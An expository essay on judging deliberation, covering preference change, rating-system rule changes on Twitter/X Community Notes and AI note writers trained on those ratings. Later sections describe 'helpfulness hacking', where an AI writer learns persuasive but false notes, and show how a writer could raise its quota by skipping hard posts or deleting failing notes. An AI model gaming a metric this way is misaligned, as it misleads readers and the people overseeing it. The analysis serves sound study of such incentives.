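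In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster describes a form of conditioning he calls adaptive preference, in which people stop wanting something because they can't have it. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. One way to tell whether his preference is adaptive is to bring the grapes within reach. If it is, he will probably want them again, but he won't if he once tasted them and found them sour. People who have only ever attended consensus meetings may say they dislike formal debate for either of these reasons.

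Philosophers also use second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Alice had a second-order preference when she told the assistant which of her future wishes to ignore. But a change of standards isn't necessarily legitimate just because the person knows how it came about and is glad of it. That test would rule out the change in the resident who is embarrassed to learn that praise had won him over, but not the change in final Alice, who endorses the influence as well as the fast food.

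We also cannot tell learning from conditioning by looking only at approval before and after; we need to know how the change happened. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers as in Bob's example can come with a different story that makes the influence seem desirable. Someone who hates early piano lessons and is later grateful for them could have the same scores as Bob.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial way to tell conformity from reconsideration, at least for opinions. Suppose four residents rate a proposal at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and after a discussion their ratings are 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. Everyone has moved halfway towards the middle, which could be conformity. Now suppose their ratings, listed in the same order, are instead 5.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 4.5. The spread is identical, but the resident who was initially the most sceptical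 now rates the proposal higher than the one who was initially the keenest, so people have apparently reconsidered. Kendall's rank correlation between the ratings before and after, which is 1 when everyone keeps their place in the order, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues applied this to two online deliberations, with 6,342 and 1,529 people, and compared participants with control groups who only answered the survey twice. Participants changed places more than the controls on 97% of the questions in the first deliberation and 93% in the second. Opinions in the control groups also converged without any discussion, which is a good reason not to treat convergence alone as a sign of deliberation.

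In a third event, a language model coded 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups. Groups moved further towards the position their members supported in discussion when those members justified their statements. New information had no comparable effect, which is some evidence against the view that people were only learning facts. This event had no control group, and bad justifications can sway people too.

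The virtual citizens' assembly would be a good place to try the same calculation, because its members all answered the same questions before and after, and the data are public. But the calculation would still measure opinions about prisons or the minimum wage, not standards for discussion. To find out whether those standards had changed, somebody would have to ask participants before and after what makes a discussion good.

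Deliberation may also change people's view of what they are arguing about. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, gives the example of nuclear power. If everyone accepts that it is safe, they can argue about whether a steady supply is worth the high cost and the long wait. If some people think it is deadly, the same vote becomes one about safety. The political philosopher Christian List calls agreement on the relevant issues meta-agreement. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer use the similar term meta-consensus, which includes accepting an opponent's values as legitimate even when one ranks them lower. Tessler and colleagues instead use that term to mean accepting an outcome because the process was fair.

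Meta-agreement can have a benefit that is separate from agreement. If everyone sees the high street as a question of how many days a week to close it, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite number, their preferences are single-peaked. Majority voting then cannot produce the kind of cycle that the Schulze method has to break. In Sahrani's computer simulations of deliberation, adding meta-agreement made such cycles rarer.

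Agreeing on the issues often reflects learning, but it can also leave out a concern. If the residents come to agree that the question is trade against clean air, a wheelchair user's need to be dropped at the chemist's door is left out without ever being debated. Afterwards, even she may judge the discussion by how well it dealt with trade and air.

### Two towns

Suppose two towns, Calder and Denby, have to decide what to do about cars on their high streets. Calder seeks consensus, so residents meet with a facilitator and revise a proposal until nobody strongly objects. Denby holds debates in which two teams argue for opposing plans and try to refute each other, and then everyone votes.

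After ten years, each town asks its residents whether the town makes decisions well, and in both towns 85% say yes. Calder's residents say that nobody gets left behind, and they think Denby turns neighbours into losers. In Denby, people say that no plan passes until somebody has done their best to wreck it, and they think Calder adopts vague compromises. The surveys are honest and the figures are correct, but they can't show which method is better, because residents judge decisions by the standards their own town taught them.

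Schweiger and colleagues found something similar in their study of managers. The groups that argued made better decisions and re-examined their own assumptions more than the consensus groups, but their members were less willing to accept the group's decision. Whether an evaluator recommended consensus or argument would therefore have depended on whether they measured success by acceptance or by the quality of the decision.

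The pattern isn't universal. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry produced better long-term planning, and participants were also more satisfied with it than with consensus. People also don't always prefer the method they grew up with. In *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution* (1978), Lind, Erickson and colleagues asked 178 university students in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany to rate ways of settling a legal dispute. Students generally preferred procedures in which the disputants control the case, even outside the two countries whose courts work that way. So some judgements hold across different upbringings, and these are worth looking for.

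### Four tests

Before newcomers to Calder attend a meeting, the researchers ask them how much weight they give to whether everyone can live with a decision and to whether it has survived strong objections. Suppose the newcomers weight the two equally at first, but 80 to 20 in favor of acceptance a year later. If they give Calder's high street decision 9 out of 10 for acceptance and 4 for surviving objections, it scores 6.5 by their old weights and 8 by their new ones. The extra 1.5 points come entirely from the change in standards.

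This would show whether and how much the process had changed its judges, but not whether the old weights were better. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot serves his initial values, it may help keep him in those patterns. Holding people to their original standards excludes changes that come from learning as well as those that come from conditioning.

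*Judges swapped between methods.* The researchers ask residents of each town to rate both towns' decisions, with these average ratings out of 10:

| Judges | Calder's decision | Denby's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of Calder | 8 | 5 |
| Residents of Denby | 6 | 7 |

Each town prefers its own decision, and home ratings average 2 points higher than away ratings. Averaged over both sets of judges, Calder's decision leads 7 to 6. The evidence would be even stronger if people in Denby had rated Calder's decision above their own, because they would have gone against what their town had taught them.

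The swap measures the home preference but doesn't show whether it is a bias, since people in Calder may understand something about consensus that outsiders miss. The average also treats the two towns' standards as equally good, which is part of the dispute. Having people live under both methods for a year would help show whether the preference is a bias, though the order in which they tried the methods might affect their answers.

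For a delayed judgement, the researchers ask again after two years, when people can see whether the shops have lost trade. Approval that came from a meeting ending pleasantly should have faded by then, and people will know more about the decision's effects. If former residents of Calder who now live elsewhere still prefer consensus, their preference is less likely to be the adaptive kind Elster described. But conditioning can last for decades, and people who defended a decision in public have a motive to keep defending it.

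One test is to use judges who took no part in the discussion, since their ratings can't be swayed by good feelings about the meeting. In the Habermas Machine study, a separate panel rated the statements, and its ratings were less favorable on some points than the participants' preferences.

Outsiders may also be judging something different from what participants judge. Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, put 99 students through mock trials while another 124 people watched. The adversary trials had two lawyers instead of one, a lawyer on the defendant's side, and a choice of lawyer. Defendants were significantly more satisfied only when they had all three. Only the number of lawyers made a significant difference to observers' satisfaction. Either taking part had distorted the defendants' judgement, or the observers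 couldn't appreciate what it is like to have someone on your side. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and the same problem would apply to any gap between Calder's residents and a panel of strangers.

Outsiders also have views about procedures. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, the political scientist Germann found that involving a randomly selected citizens' panel can substantially increase how legitimate the public considers a decision process. So outsiders who know how a statement was produced may rate it higher or lower for that reason. If researchers hide its origin, outsiders can judge only the text, and a defender of pure procedural justice will object that the evaluation leaves out what matters, which is the procedure.

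### Choosing the judges

If all four tests favoured Calder, even a stubborn resident of Denby would have little basis for objecting. More probably the tests would disagree, and the researchers would have to decide whose judgement counts most. They could trust newcomers for their independence, veterans for their experience, or strangers because they have nothing at stake. Each choice assumes a view of what makes a good judge, and that view also has to be judged by some standard. The researchers could ask a panel to set that standard, but they would then need a standard for choosing the panel.

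Carroll and colleagues encountered the same regress when they compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that in many settings the system could do nothing. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved it.

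The regress is less of a problem for some claims than for others. People in both towns can check whether trade on the high street fell by counting receipts. Agreement among judges with very different histories is also worth more than the same number of votes from one town, because those judges are less likely to share a bias. For the remaining questions, the towns could appoint a panel together, each naming half the members with no right to object to the other's choices. They could instead keep talking until both were content with every name, but that would mean choosing the panel by Calder's own method.

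## How contributors adapt to the score

Calder and Denby are invented, but Twitter (now X) changed the rules of a real rating system twice in 2022. The ratings from before and after are public, so researchers have studied both changes as natural experiments. Twitter did not randomly assign contributors to the old or new rules, so other events in those months could explain some of the results.

| | First change | Second change |
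|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 February 2022 | September 2022 for new contributors, 21 December for everyone else |
| Old rule | A note became Helpful if 84% of its raters approved | Any contributor could write notes |
| New rule | A note needs approval from raters who usually disagree | Contributors earn the right to write by giving ratings that match final verdicts |

The first change affected what a rating does for the note. The second affected what it does for the rater.

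### From majority rule to bridging

In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared the eight months before the first change with the seven months after it. Raters had a chance to adapt, because they could read in a banner on the rating screen that majority rule no longer decided a note's status and that the new requirement "helps prevent one-sided ratings".

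Bertani and colleagues fitted the rating model to each period, using a total of 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors (anyone active in both periods counts twice). In both periods, raters and notes formed two peaks on the line of disagreement, but the peaks were less distinct after the change. Raters' average generosity and the note intercepts hardly changed. The peaks faded gradually over several months, which the researchers interpret in one place as a sign of a more varied population and in another as a sign of people adapting.

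The number of people rating notes doubled between the two periods, from 6,155 to 12,813. But the number whose ratings the model used barely changed, from 2,196 to 2,171, because the software leaves out people with few ratings and those who often disagree with its provisional verdicts. The rater factors therefore cover 36% of raters in the first period and 17% in the second, and in both periods they exclude some of the most persistent dissenters.

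Bertani and colleagues found a smaller difference when they looked only at contributors active in both periods. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, it fell from 0.128 to 0.090 for raters and from 0.142 to 0.073 for notes. So newcomers probably explain part of the change, but not all of it.

### Who rates whom

The researchers also built a network of contributors directly from the ratings, without using the model. Each link runs from a rater to the author of the notes they rated, and is positive if the ratings were clearly favourable or negative if they were clearly unfavourable. A single rating is too uncertain to count, so a link requires at least two ratings of the same author's notes.

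The share of negative links rose from 0.320 to 0.390. To see whether the negative links ran mainly between two camps, Bertani and colleagues calculated a score called alignment. They divided the contributors into two camps so that as few links as possible were out of place, meaning negative within a camp or positive between camps. They then shuffled the positive and negative signs at random and divided the contributors again in the same way. If the real network has 26 links out of place and the shuffled ones average 100, alignment is 1 − 26/100 = 0.74.

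Alignment fell from 0.740 before the change to 0.649 after it. The later figure means there were about 35 misplaced links for every 100 in the shuffled networks. Contributors had become more negative, but their negativity followed camp lines less predictably. Newcomers can't have caused this, because both changes were larger when the later network included only people from the earlier one. Among those people, alignment fell to 0.620 and the negative share rose to 0.446.

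The rise in negative links suggests that many people became harsher towards authors on their own side, since greater kindness to the other camp alone would have reduced the number of negative links. A bridging rule might well encourage this harshness, because a note that pleases only one side no longer succeeds. Counting the two kinds of misplaced link separately would show whether this happened, but Bertani and colleagues report only the total.

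They suggest that the negativity arose for a different reason. New contributors had to earn the right to write notes, and rating notes Not Helpful is an easy way to do so because one obvious flaw is enough to justify the rating. But that requirement began only in September 2022, the last month of their data, and at first applied only to new contributors, so it can hardly explain why the increase was largest among people who had joined before March.

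Two other events coincided with the switch to bridging. Poynter (2022) reported on 3 March that some ordinary Twitter users would start seeing highly rated notes in their feeds. Until then, only the roughly 10,000 people in the programme could see any notes. Contributors may have rated more strictly once the public was watching. Russia had invaded Ukraine the week before. Andreou and Sirivianos later found that notes on Ukraine divide raters along a second line, separate from the political one. A new dispute of that kind would lower alignment even if everyone stayed as partisan as before, because the disagreements would no longer fit two camps as well. The later network did break up into more communities.

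Bertani and colleagues also checked whether the notes had improved. They drew 80 notes at random from each period and had ten outside evaluators judge each one. On average, 58% of evaluators found an earlier note helpful, compared with 64% for a later one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). A study would need roughly 270 notes from each period to have a good chance of detecting a gap of this size.

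The researchers drew the notes without regard to the verdicts the notes had received, so this check concerns what people wrote, although the researchers present it as a test of whether the new algorithm selected better notes. To test the selection, they would need to compare the notes that each rule marked Helpful.

### Earning the right to write

In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes once it reached five. According to the guide quoted by Social Media Today, the score falls when someone "rates a note opposite the status it later reaches". It rises when the two match. Raters therefore benefit from correctly predicting a note's eventual status.

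Suppose a rater privately values a note at 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, but expects the consensus to be 0.8. She wants to be honest and also to match the consensus, and she gives matching half as much weight as honesty. If her discomfort grows with the square of each gap, she will choose the rating $a$ that minimises

$$(a-0.2)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-0.8)^2$$

The minimum is where $2(a-0.2)+(a-0.8)=0$, which gives $a=0.4$. Her rating is an average of the two values, with her own view counting twice. Real raters have only three options, so some people in her position would choose Somewhat Helpful instead of Not Helpful.

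A shift of this size can change a verdict. In the simplified rating model from the discussion of Community Notes, the global mean is 0.2 and raters are at +0.8 or −0.8. In this example, raters on the plus side give a note an average of 0.8, and everyone on the minus side is like this rater.

| Raters on the minus side | Plus side's average | Minus side's average | Note factor | Note intercept | Result |
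|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate honestly | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.3 | Hidden |
| Lean towards the expected consensus | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Shown |

The note reaches the 0.40 threshold only because people on the minus side rated it favourably, expecting it to succeed. Their ratings also make it look less divisive than it is. Those who rated it favourably improve their Rating Impact, which may encourage them to guess again.

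The model in Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, works in much the same way, but its two weights add up to one and depend on the note:

$$a=\rho\,r+(1-\rho)\,m$$

Here $r$ is the rater's private view, $m$ is the consensus they expect, and $\rho$ is the weight on honesty. In the example above, $\rho=2/3$. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that $\rho$ falls as a note becomes more controversial. If it fell to 1/3, the same rater would give 0.6. They also allow raters to differ in the consensus they expect, and assume that private views follow the platform's own rating model plus random noise.

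If everyone in this model rates honestly, the estimates of helpfulness provably become accurate as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people conform, the estimate for at least one note stays wrong however many raters and notes there are. Conformity also moves the estimated positions of minority raters towards the majority, and those closest to the middle are placed on the majority's side. The minority then appears to shrink, although nobody's private view has changed.

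The assumption about controversial notes is debatable. Rating Impact depends on the status a note later reaches, so rating a note that never gets a verdict doesn't change the score. Divisive notes often never get one, so someone who wants a higher score might do better to skip them and rate notes with obvious verdicts.

Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, argued in the interview he gave with his colleagues that contributors have "skin in the game" because their ratings elevate notes. Raters who care about a particular note therefore have more reason to rate it sincerely than those who mainly want permission to write.

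### Smaller minorities and safer topics

Alimohammadi and colleagues refitted the rating model for every week from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the results before and after 1 October. The share of raters in the "minority", meaning the side of the line with fewer raters, whatever its politics, fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Their average distance from the centre fell from 0.522 to 0.413, so those who remained also looked more moderate.

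The researchers compared people who were active before October with people who joined between October and January, to separate adaptation from changes in membership. Over those three months, the share of early users on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8%, while the share among new users barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.5%. The results went in the same direction with a newer version of X's code, but the share among early users fell less than half as much, from 30.8% to 27.8%.

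Alimohammadi and colleagues take this as evidence that people who had experienced the change of policy became more strategic. But the policy applied to the two groups at different times. New users had to earn the right to write notes from the time they joined, while most early users were exempt until late December. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) quotes the programme's announcement of 21 December, which extended the requirement "retroactively" to all contributors. So the group whose behaviour changed was mostly exempt until the last few days of the comparison.

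The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Early users may have cared about their scores anyway, or guessed that the rule would soon apply to them. New users may have conformed from the start, leaving them no reason to shift their positions. The figures for all raters run until May 2023, so they include several months when the rule applied to everyone, but they also include many more newcomers.

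The evidence on what people chose to rate has a similar problem. In a group of 1,052 contributors who had joined before the change, the share of minority raters' activity devoted to controversial topics fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters in the 12 weeks after 1 October. Their total activity did not fall. This would fit with minority raters avoiding notes where they might end up on the wrong side, but the 12 weeks ended on 24 December, only three days after the rule reached most of them.

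Controversial topics also benefited less from a general rise in Helpful notes. Before October, about 6% of posts received a first note that eventually became Helpful, whether or not the topic was controversial. Afterwards the figure was 12.6% for controversial topics and 19.9% for the others. Alimohammadi and colleagues mention that the platform relaxed its definition of helpfulness at around the same time. This may partly explain both increases. Their list of controversial topics includes the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo but not climate change, though two other ways of sorting notes by topic gave broadly similar results.

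A drop in the minority's share in autumn 2022 could have many causes. Notes became visible throughout the United States that October and worldwide in December, and Elon Musk bought Twitter in between.

In the December announcement, the Community Notes team said the rule had greatly increased average note quality, but gave no figures. If the team measured quality by contributors' ratings, conformity would also have raised that measure.

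### Less partisan, or better at guessing

The two papers report similar changes, with the two peaks in the distribution of rater factors becoming less distinct. Bertani and colleagues call this a decrease in polarisation, while Alimohammadi and colleagues see strategic conformity.

The factors can't show which interpretation is right, because the model estimates them from the ratings alone. A rater who sincerely values a note at 0.4 looks the same as one who values it at 0.2 and leans towards the expected consensus. The factors are also relative to other contributors' ratings. The weekly model uses all the ratings up to that point, so an early contributor's factor can still change when other people join, even if that contributor rates nothing new.

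Alimohammadi and colleagues followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after October, and measured how well the match between a rater's position and a note's predicted the rating. The correlation fell from 0.792 to 0.525, so viewpoint predicted these people's ratings less well than before. They may have become either fairer or more conformist.

The model's error in predicting ratings one week ahead was also 76% higher after October. This is some evidence against the conformity explanation, because people who all aim for the same expected verdict should become easier to predict, unless their guesses about it vary widely. New contributors and unfamiliar subjects seem at least as likely to have caused the extra error.

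The network gives better evidence that behaviour itself changed after the first switch, because it doesn't depend on estimated positions and the result holds among existing contributors. But it doesn't show why people acted as they did. Someone may reject a poor note from their own side because they have become fairer, or because they expect it to fail. The network also covers only the first switch. Repeating the analysis around September and December would show whether the second produced a similar pattern.

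A more direct test would be to ask contributors to rate some notes privately, after telling them that these ratings would affect neither the notes nor their own scores. Contributors who had become less partisan would rate the same way in private as in public. If contributors' private ratings were further from the expected verdict than their public ones, the gap would measure how much they conform.

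### Rewarding something other than agreement

A platform could reduce the pressure to conform by basing raters' influence on their consistency instead of on whether they match the verdict. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a method that fits the usual model, calculates how far each rating is from the model's prediction, and then fits the model again, weighting each rater by one divided by the variance of that rater's errors. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.1 has a variance of 0.01 and a weight of 100, while one whose ratings typically differ by 0.4 has a variance of 0.16 and a weight of about 6.

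The model's predictions already allow for a rater's generosity and viewpoint, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can still have a high weight. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, and the mean error by 6%. But better predictions don't necessarily lead to better choices of notes. The proof that these weights give the most precise estimates assumes that everyone rates honestly. Alimohammadi and colleagues say whether the method would change raters' incentives is a separate question.

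Goyal and colleagues object that weighting raters by consistency can reward the wrong people. Pure partisans are easy to predict once the model has estimated which side they are on, and so are people who call everything helpful. A thoughtful rater whose views don't fit on a single ideological scale is harder to predict and would lose influence. In ratings from before the 2024 US election, such weights rose sharply towards the ideological extremes.

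Their own model instead relies on how closely each rater follows the estimated quality of notes. It multiplies the note intercept by the rater's number, $q_u$:

$$\hat{r}_{un}=\mu+i_u+q_u i_n+f_u f_n$$

Suppose three notes have estimated intercepts of 0.4, 0 and −0.4. If a rater's scores are 0.4, 0 and −0.4 after the model has removed the effects of the rater's generosity and viewpoint, $q_u$ is 1. If the scores are 0.2, 0 and −0.2, $q_u$ is 0.5. If they are unrelated to the intercepts, $q_u$ is close to 0. These figures leave out a penalty that pulls $q_u$ towards 1 so that newcomers begin with normal influence. In the fitted model, the typical rater stays at about 1, while the lowest 1% have less than half the normal influence.

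The number seems to reflect something stable about a rater. Goyal and colleagues randomly split each person's ratings into two halves and made a simpler estimate of it from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. This shows that raters differ reliably in how they respond to the estimated quality, but it can't show that the estimated quality is correct.

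The researchers tested the new model on simulated ratings of notes whose true quality they had set. When 30% of raters voted purely by ideology, answered at random, or gave every note the same rating, the model reduced the error in estimating quality from 0.194 to 0.143.

None of the raters in the artificial data tried to guess the verdict. A rater who correctly guessed each note's final score and copied it would have a $q_u$ of about 1 while adding no independent information. Goyal and colleagues respond to the worry that their model rewards conformity by arguing that an expert who spots a flaw most people miss will gain influence once later raters recognise it. This is reassuring only if later raters don't just follow the verdict they expect. Adding raters who guess the verdict to the artificial data would be a simple way to test how many of them the model can tolerate.

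Groups can also coordinate their ratings to fake consensus. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) reports that fewer than ten ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes past the threshold. X has since deployed protections against this.

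## AI note writers trained on the score

People who rate notes have to guess which ones the Community Notes algorithm will approve. A language model can learn the pattern from millions of past ratings and write notes to fit it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed training AI writers this way while leaving all the rating to people. Three of the nine researchers worked on Community Notes at X, which has since built a similar AI writer.

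### Ratings as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. Chatbot developers often base the reward on a small group of people's choices between pairs of answers. Li and colleagues wanted to base it on Community Notes ratings, and called this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The system would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept and use that as the reward. The Habermas Machine has a similar design, and Michiel Bakker worked on both.

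In the simplified rating model from the discussion of Community Notes, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus 0.2. Suppose the reward model predicts that a draft will average 1 on the plus side and 0.3 on the minus side. Its reward is 0.45. A more tactful draft, with predicted averages of 0.85 and 0.65, gets 0.55, so training favours the tactful wording. If the tactful draft contains a wrong figure that raters don't notice, it still gets 0.55, so training does nothing to correct the figure.

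Li and colleagues call this danger "helpfulness hacking". A model might learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are false, and a more capable one could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They also fear that human writers would lose motivation, that AI notes would all share one "optimally inoffensive" style, and that there would be more notes than people could rate. They warn that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would quickly settle on safe, bland notes. Their suggested remedies include extra rewards for unusual notes, and a pair of AI systems that argue for and against a note to help raters judge it.

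### From post to published note

AI writers fetch posts and submit notes through an API, an interface for programs. The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, describe how it worked in June 2026. At nearly every stage, it predicted whether a note would become Helpful, or something close to that.

The API sorts posts into four feeds according to how strongly users have signalled that they want a note. The smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day. The largest averaged about 24,000, including posts on which someone had only asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether a claim was true. The Community Writer's Notable Post Model then estimates whether any note on a post is likely to become Helpful, based on the post's text, its views, likes and replies, and how earlier notes on the same author's posts fared.

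Two language models write the drafts. Grok 4.20 follows detailed instructions, while CN Grok needs only brief ones because it has had extra training on what people previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues only outline that training, so it is unclear how closely it follows the 2025 proposal. Either model can decline to write if the post isn't misleading.

Each model produces up to three drafts, and a program called ClaimOpinion picks each model's best draft. ClaimOpinion, which was trained on past verdicts and raters' reasons for their ratings, predicts whether people will think a note answers the post's claim and expresses no opinion.

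The drafts must then pass several filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors. One is a version of Grok trained to predict whether a note will become Helpful. Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that raters rejected or the Community Writer deleted. A third checks whether pictures in the cited source match those in the post. This third filter is the closest the system comes to checking facts, though its stated purpose, too, is to catch notes unlikely to become Helpful.

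Once a submitted note has three ratings from contributors, the Deletion Model checks it every minute. The model receives separate counts of ratings from contributors at each end of the line of disagreement and in the middle, and deletes the note if the note is unlikely to succeed.

The table shows how many posts reached each stage between 2 and 29 June 2026.

| Feed | Posts | Passed the post model | Received a draft | Received a submitted note | Received a Helpful note |
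|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

Including second attempts and revisions, the Community Writer drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, submitted notes on about 40,000 and had notes rated Helpful on about 3,600. Some posts appear in more than one feed, so these totals count them more than once. Contributors therefore saw notes on only about one in six of the posts it had drafted notes for.

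Miller and colleagues report the system's success in the same terms. In those four weeks the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while receiving 22% of contributors' ratings. These shares imply that it produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating as everyone else did. Part of the difference comes from deletion, which stops people from rating notes that are already failing.

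These figures are good evidence that X has built a system that writes notes people approve of. But they couldn't reveal helpfulness hacking, because a false note that fooled raters would count as a success. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it was published before X allowed AI writers.

### The quota

X also uses verdicts to decide how much each AI writer may submit. The daily limit depends on the writer's hit rate:

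$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{Helpful}-\text{Not Helpful}}{\text{all counted notes}}$$

The usual calculation covers the past 14 days and leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for covering posts few people see. A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500.

Suppose a writer submits 100 notes and all of them get enough ratings to count. Fifteen become Helpful, 5 become Not Helpful and 80 stay undecided. The hit rate is (15 − 5)/100 = 10%, so the writer may submit 50 notes a day. If it had skipped 50 of the posts whose notes stayed undecided, with its other notes unchanged, the hit rate would have been (15 − 5)/50 = 20%, which allows 500 notes a day.

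It could also have reached 20% by improving 10 of the undecided notes enough to make them Helpful. Readers would have seen 25 notes instead of 15, but the quota would be the same. A developer may find it much easier to learn which posts to skip than to learn to write a note that both sides accept.

Deleting notes can also help a writer. Miller and colleagues say that deleted notes still count towards the total, so removing undecided notes doesn't raise the hit rate. But if the writer deletes the 5 failing notes before they become Not Helpful, they presumably no longer count against it in the numerator. Its hit rate would then be 15/100, enough for 200 notes a day.

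The quota has safeguards. A writer's limit can't exceed five times its recent daily average, so the rise to 500 would come in stages. If three of a writer's last five verdicts are Not Helpful, the limit drops to 5 a day. These rules protect raters from a sudden increase in bad notes, but they don't encourage a writer to take on a difficult post.

The hit rate is the same whatever the 50 skipped posts contained, so it can't be used to tell whether skipping them was a loss. If they were jokes that nobody needed explained, the writer has learned good judgement and saved people's time. But readers have lost any chance of seeing a correction if the posts were false claims about an election, on which a sound note would have split the raters.

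### Do AI writers avoid contested subjects?

The post model discards some posts on which a note could have succeeded. In June, the largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts that received a Helpful note from a human writer before filtering and 55.8% after, so the model removed about a quarter of such posts from the feed. Miller and colleagues don't break down the discarded posts by subject, so these could be politically contested posts or just posts with few views.

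*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) offers some evidence against avoidance. For the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours light regulation, Purnell compared 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts with 392,451 human notes, all written between September 2025 and March 2026. AI notes reached Helpful status more often than human notes in every main subject, including the most divisive.

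| Subject | AI notes that became Helpful | Human notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| War and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| All subjects | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Purnell concludes that AI writers can extend corrections to contested topics. But a writer that picked only the easiest political posts would also have a high success rate on politics. To find out whether AI writers avoid contested posts, researchers would need to start from the posts on which users had requested a note, and compare how often AI writers declined the contested ones with how often they declined the rest.

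Of the 22,499 undecided AI notes, Purnell classes 7,040 as having too few ratings. A filter held back the other 15,459, about half of all the notes the AI accounts wrote. Purnell says this filter catches notes whose support comes mainly from one political side. If that is right, these writers were not avoiding divisive posts. However, the data end in March, and X paused changes to the Community Writer for the June measurements, so the March data and the June measurements cover different stages of a fast-changing system.

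Judging by the same numbers, Purnell may overestimate how many more AI notes would become Helpful if enough people rated them. Purnell's estimate is 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings. It comes from applying each AI writer's "verdict success rate" to its notes. This rate, which Purnell introduces, ignores undecided notes and is 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. But most AI notes that did get enough ratings stayed undecided, and only 26% became Helpful. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 7,040 notes would become Helpful.

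The verdict success rate does have one advantage over the hit rate. In the example above, it stays at 15 out of 20, or 75%, even if the writer skips the 50 posts.

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. They gave this reason in 50.6% of Not Helpful ratings for AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI writer accurately explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Purnell reports that Nathan Young, an independent developer, added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric after the first version of his AI writer produced too many poor notes. So an AI writer that learns to decline more posts may be correcting a real fault.

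The incentive is clearest for a specialist. DiResta runs an AI writer that covers only US elections, and has found that accurate, neutrally worded notes on partisan claims often don't appear. A writer with a hit rate of 4% is limited to 12 notes a day and the smallest feed. A developer in that position could get a larger quota by adding notes on celebrity rumours and scams, or by dropping elections.

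### An AI writer in the field

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Their test is independent of X's Community Writer, though both researchers also worked on the 2025 proposal.

Of the notes written by people, 18.02% became Helpful, compared with 13.07% of those written by AI. But the comparison was uneven, because an AI writer can see a post only after enough users have flagged it, while people can write a note at any time. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the scoring model pulls the intercepts of notes with few ratings towards zero.

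Li and Bakker tried two ways to adjust for this. They first compared individual ratings, allowing for differences between raters and notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political middle scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, one of the sides the AI writer needed to convince.

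They then kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and recalculated the scores. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. With so few ratings left, hardly any notes reached Helpful status (2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human ones), and the difference between those rates was not significant.

When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings tied 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, the AI note was rated higher 54.4% of the time.

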